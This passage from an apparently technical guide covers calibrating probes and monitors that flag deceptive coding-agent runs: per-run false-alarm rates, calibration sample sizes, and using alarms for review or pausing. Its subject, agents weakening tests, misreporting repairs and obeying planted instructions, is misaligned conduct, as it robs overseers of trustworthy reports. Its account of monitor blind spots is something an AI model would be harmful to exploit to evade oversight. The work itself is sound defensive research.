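Turns in the same run are not independent, because they share a task, a history and often the same files. Suppose 5 per cent of harmless runs are library upgrades in which the agent properly edits one test after another. If the payments probe fires on 40 per cent of the turns in these runs and never in other harmless runs, it still fires on 2 per cent of harmless turns overall, but it flags only 5 per cent of harmless runs instead of the 64 per cent expected if turns were independent.

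Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives limits on the share of harmless runs flagged that hold for any kind of dependence between turns. With n turns and a false-alarm rate of p per turn, the share lies between p and np, or between p and 100 per cent if np is larger than that. For 50 turns at 2 per cent, it could in principle be anywhere from 2 per cent, if the same runs set off an alarm at every turn, to 100 per cent, if no run sets off more than one.

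*AgentDecept*'s own figures suggest that its false alarms are strongly clustered. Because AUROC is one minus the average false-positive rate over thresholds at the positive runs' scores, it limits how many harmless runs the probe can have flagged. At the 2 per cent threshold, the probe missed 16 of the 37 positive runs. Lowering the threshold to the score of any missed run would flag at least as many harmless runs as before. If the AUROC compares whole runs, it follows that

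1 − 0.979 ≥ (16/37) × share of harmless runs flagged,

so the share is at most about 5 per cent. Independent turns would have given about 28 per cent for runs of 16 turns. The neutral turns used to set the threshold may have differed from those in the test runs, which would also help explain the gap.

At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent per run, about 1 per cent of flagged runs would be deceptive. This is much better than the result for independent turns, but it may not hold for runs of 50 turns or for another company's tasks. To check, the team has to run the whole alarm rule on complete harmless runs and count how many it flags. *AgentForesight* (2026) did this for language models that audit an agent's transcript during the run. One model flagged 2.4 per cent of the safe runs and another flagged 97.6 per cent.

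### How many harmless runs are enough

A strict threshold needs many harmless runs behind it. The simplest method is to collect m independent harmless runs and set the threshold at the highest score among them. To be 95 per cent confident that it will flag at most a share α of new harmless runs, the team needs

m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α).

This gives 59 runs for a limit of 5 per cent and 299 for 1 per cent. Ten attempts at the same task do not count as ten independent runs. In one of Gao's experiments, a probe had an AUROC of 0.874, but Gao's procedure set no threshold because there were only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration.

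The guarantee also requires new runs to resemble the ones used for calibration. Gao tested this on agents that read planted instructions, counting ten attempts at the same task as one case. The threshold was meant to flag at most 10 per cent of the cases that included a harmless attempt, but it flagged 14 of 75, or 18.7 per cent. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of a result this bad would have been about 0.2 per cent.

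Another probe in that experiment had an AUROC of 0.922 over individual attempts, yet at the threshold for 5 per cent false alarms it flagged none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. An AUROC covers every threshold, including many that would raise too many alarms to be usable. The team should therefore choose between probes by how many bad runs each one flags at the false-alarm rate the team can accept.

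### Matching the evidence to the use

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm.

| Use | Most costly error | Earlier tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting runs for review | Leaving a bad run unread | Detection in finished runs, comparison with a text monitor, a labelled sample of real runs |
| Pausing an action | Interrupting good runs | Prediction before the decisive step, false alarms per run under the real scaffold, forks with and without the pause |
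| Reporting a finding about the model | Publishing a finding that is false or has the wrong name | Activations from the acting model, rival names, repeated results, and steering or ablation for any causal claim |

**Sorting** runs for review can be very useful even when most alarms are false. With the 5 per cent limit derived from *AgentDecept*, about 99 per cent of the probe's alarms would be false, but reviewers would find 57 per cent of the deceptive runs while reading at most 50 harmless runs in 1,000. Reading the same number at random would find about 5 per cent of the deceptive runs. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using their detector this way. At a false-positive rate of 10 per cent, 25 per cent of its alarms would be correct if one run in 20 failed, but only 6 per cent if one in 100 did. They also advise keeping the alarms in the audit record, since someone could otherwise use the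 scores to quietly discard failed runs.

Even on test data, a large share of a monitor's alarms are often false. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that between 39.4 and 57.9 per cent of the alarms from widely used safety monitors were for safe runs. The share would probably be higher in ordinary traffic, where unsafe runs are rarer.

**Pausing** is riskier, because an interruption can spoil a run that was going well. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) sets out the trade-off. Let f be the share of runs that would fail, r the chance that an intervention rescues such a run, and d the chance that it spoils a good one. The intervention helps if f r > (1 − f) d, or

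f > d / (r + d).

For an alarm, f is the share of flagged runs that would go wrong. In Li and colleagues' steering experiment, r was about 0.56 and d about 0.27, so steering helps only if more than about a third of flagged runs would otherwise be deceptive. If the share is 1 per cent, as in the *AgentDecept* example, steering would do far more harm than good. Pausing the agent while the engineer reads the transcript, then letting it continue, should spoil fewer runs, but the team has to test that too. The formula also gives equal weight to a rescued run and a spoiled one, which is wrong if one false report could harm the company much more than a delay.

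Automatic intervention therefore needs a strict threshold, even if the monitor then misses most failures. A monitor in *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), which looks for repetitive behaviour in a coding agent's actions, caught only 11.3 per cent of failures at its strictest setting but raised no false alarms in the test. A second check can also help. The Gemini researchers used their probe alone for clear cases and passed uncertain ones to a language model. This gave a slightly lower error than using the language model for everything, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. They set the probe's threshold by weighting the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks.

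**Reporting** a finding about the model needs the strongest evidence, because other people may rely on it without seeing the runs. To claim that its model deceives users, the team also needs to know how high the probe's scores are for models that don't. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* points out that this comparison is difficult, because models trained differently may write at different lengths or in different styles, and either can change the scores. The *AgentDecept* probe could support a finding about what Gemini's transcripts contain, but not about what Gemini represented while writing them.

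### A claim the team could defend

The payments team can now fill in its template. The figures are invented, but the wording could serve for a real probe:

> *This claim covers the current version of the agent, working on repair tasks in the company's own code, with a shell, a file editor, permission to edit tests and automatic compaction. We read the agent's own activations at layer 20 with a linear probe named "the agent edits a test", and take the highest token score in each step. When this score first reaches 0.97, at a step before the agent has weakened a test or reported a repair that it did not make, the agent does one of these things within the next 10 steps in 12 per cent of cases (24 of 200; 95 per cent interval 8 to 17). At matched steps with a score below 0.97, it does so in 0.5 per cent of cases (10 of 2,000; interval 0.3 to 0.9). Over whole runs from September to November 2026,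 the threshold flagged 1.8 per cent of harmless runs. With the same number of alarms, a classifier that read only the text was right in 9 per cent of cases. We use the score to choose runs for review. We do not claim that the agent intends to deceive anyone, or that pausing it after an alarm would help.*
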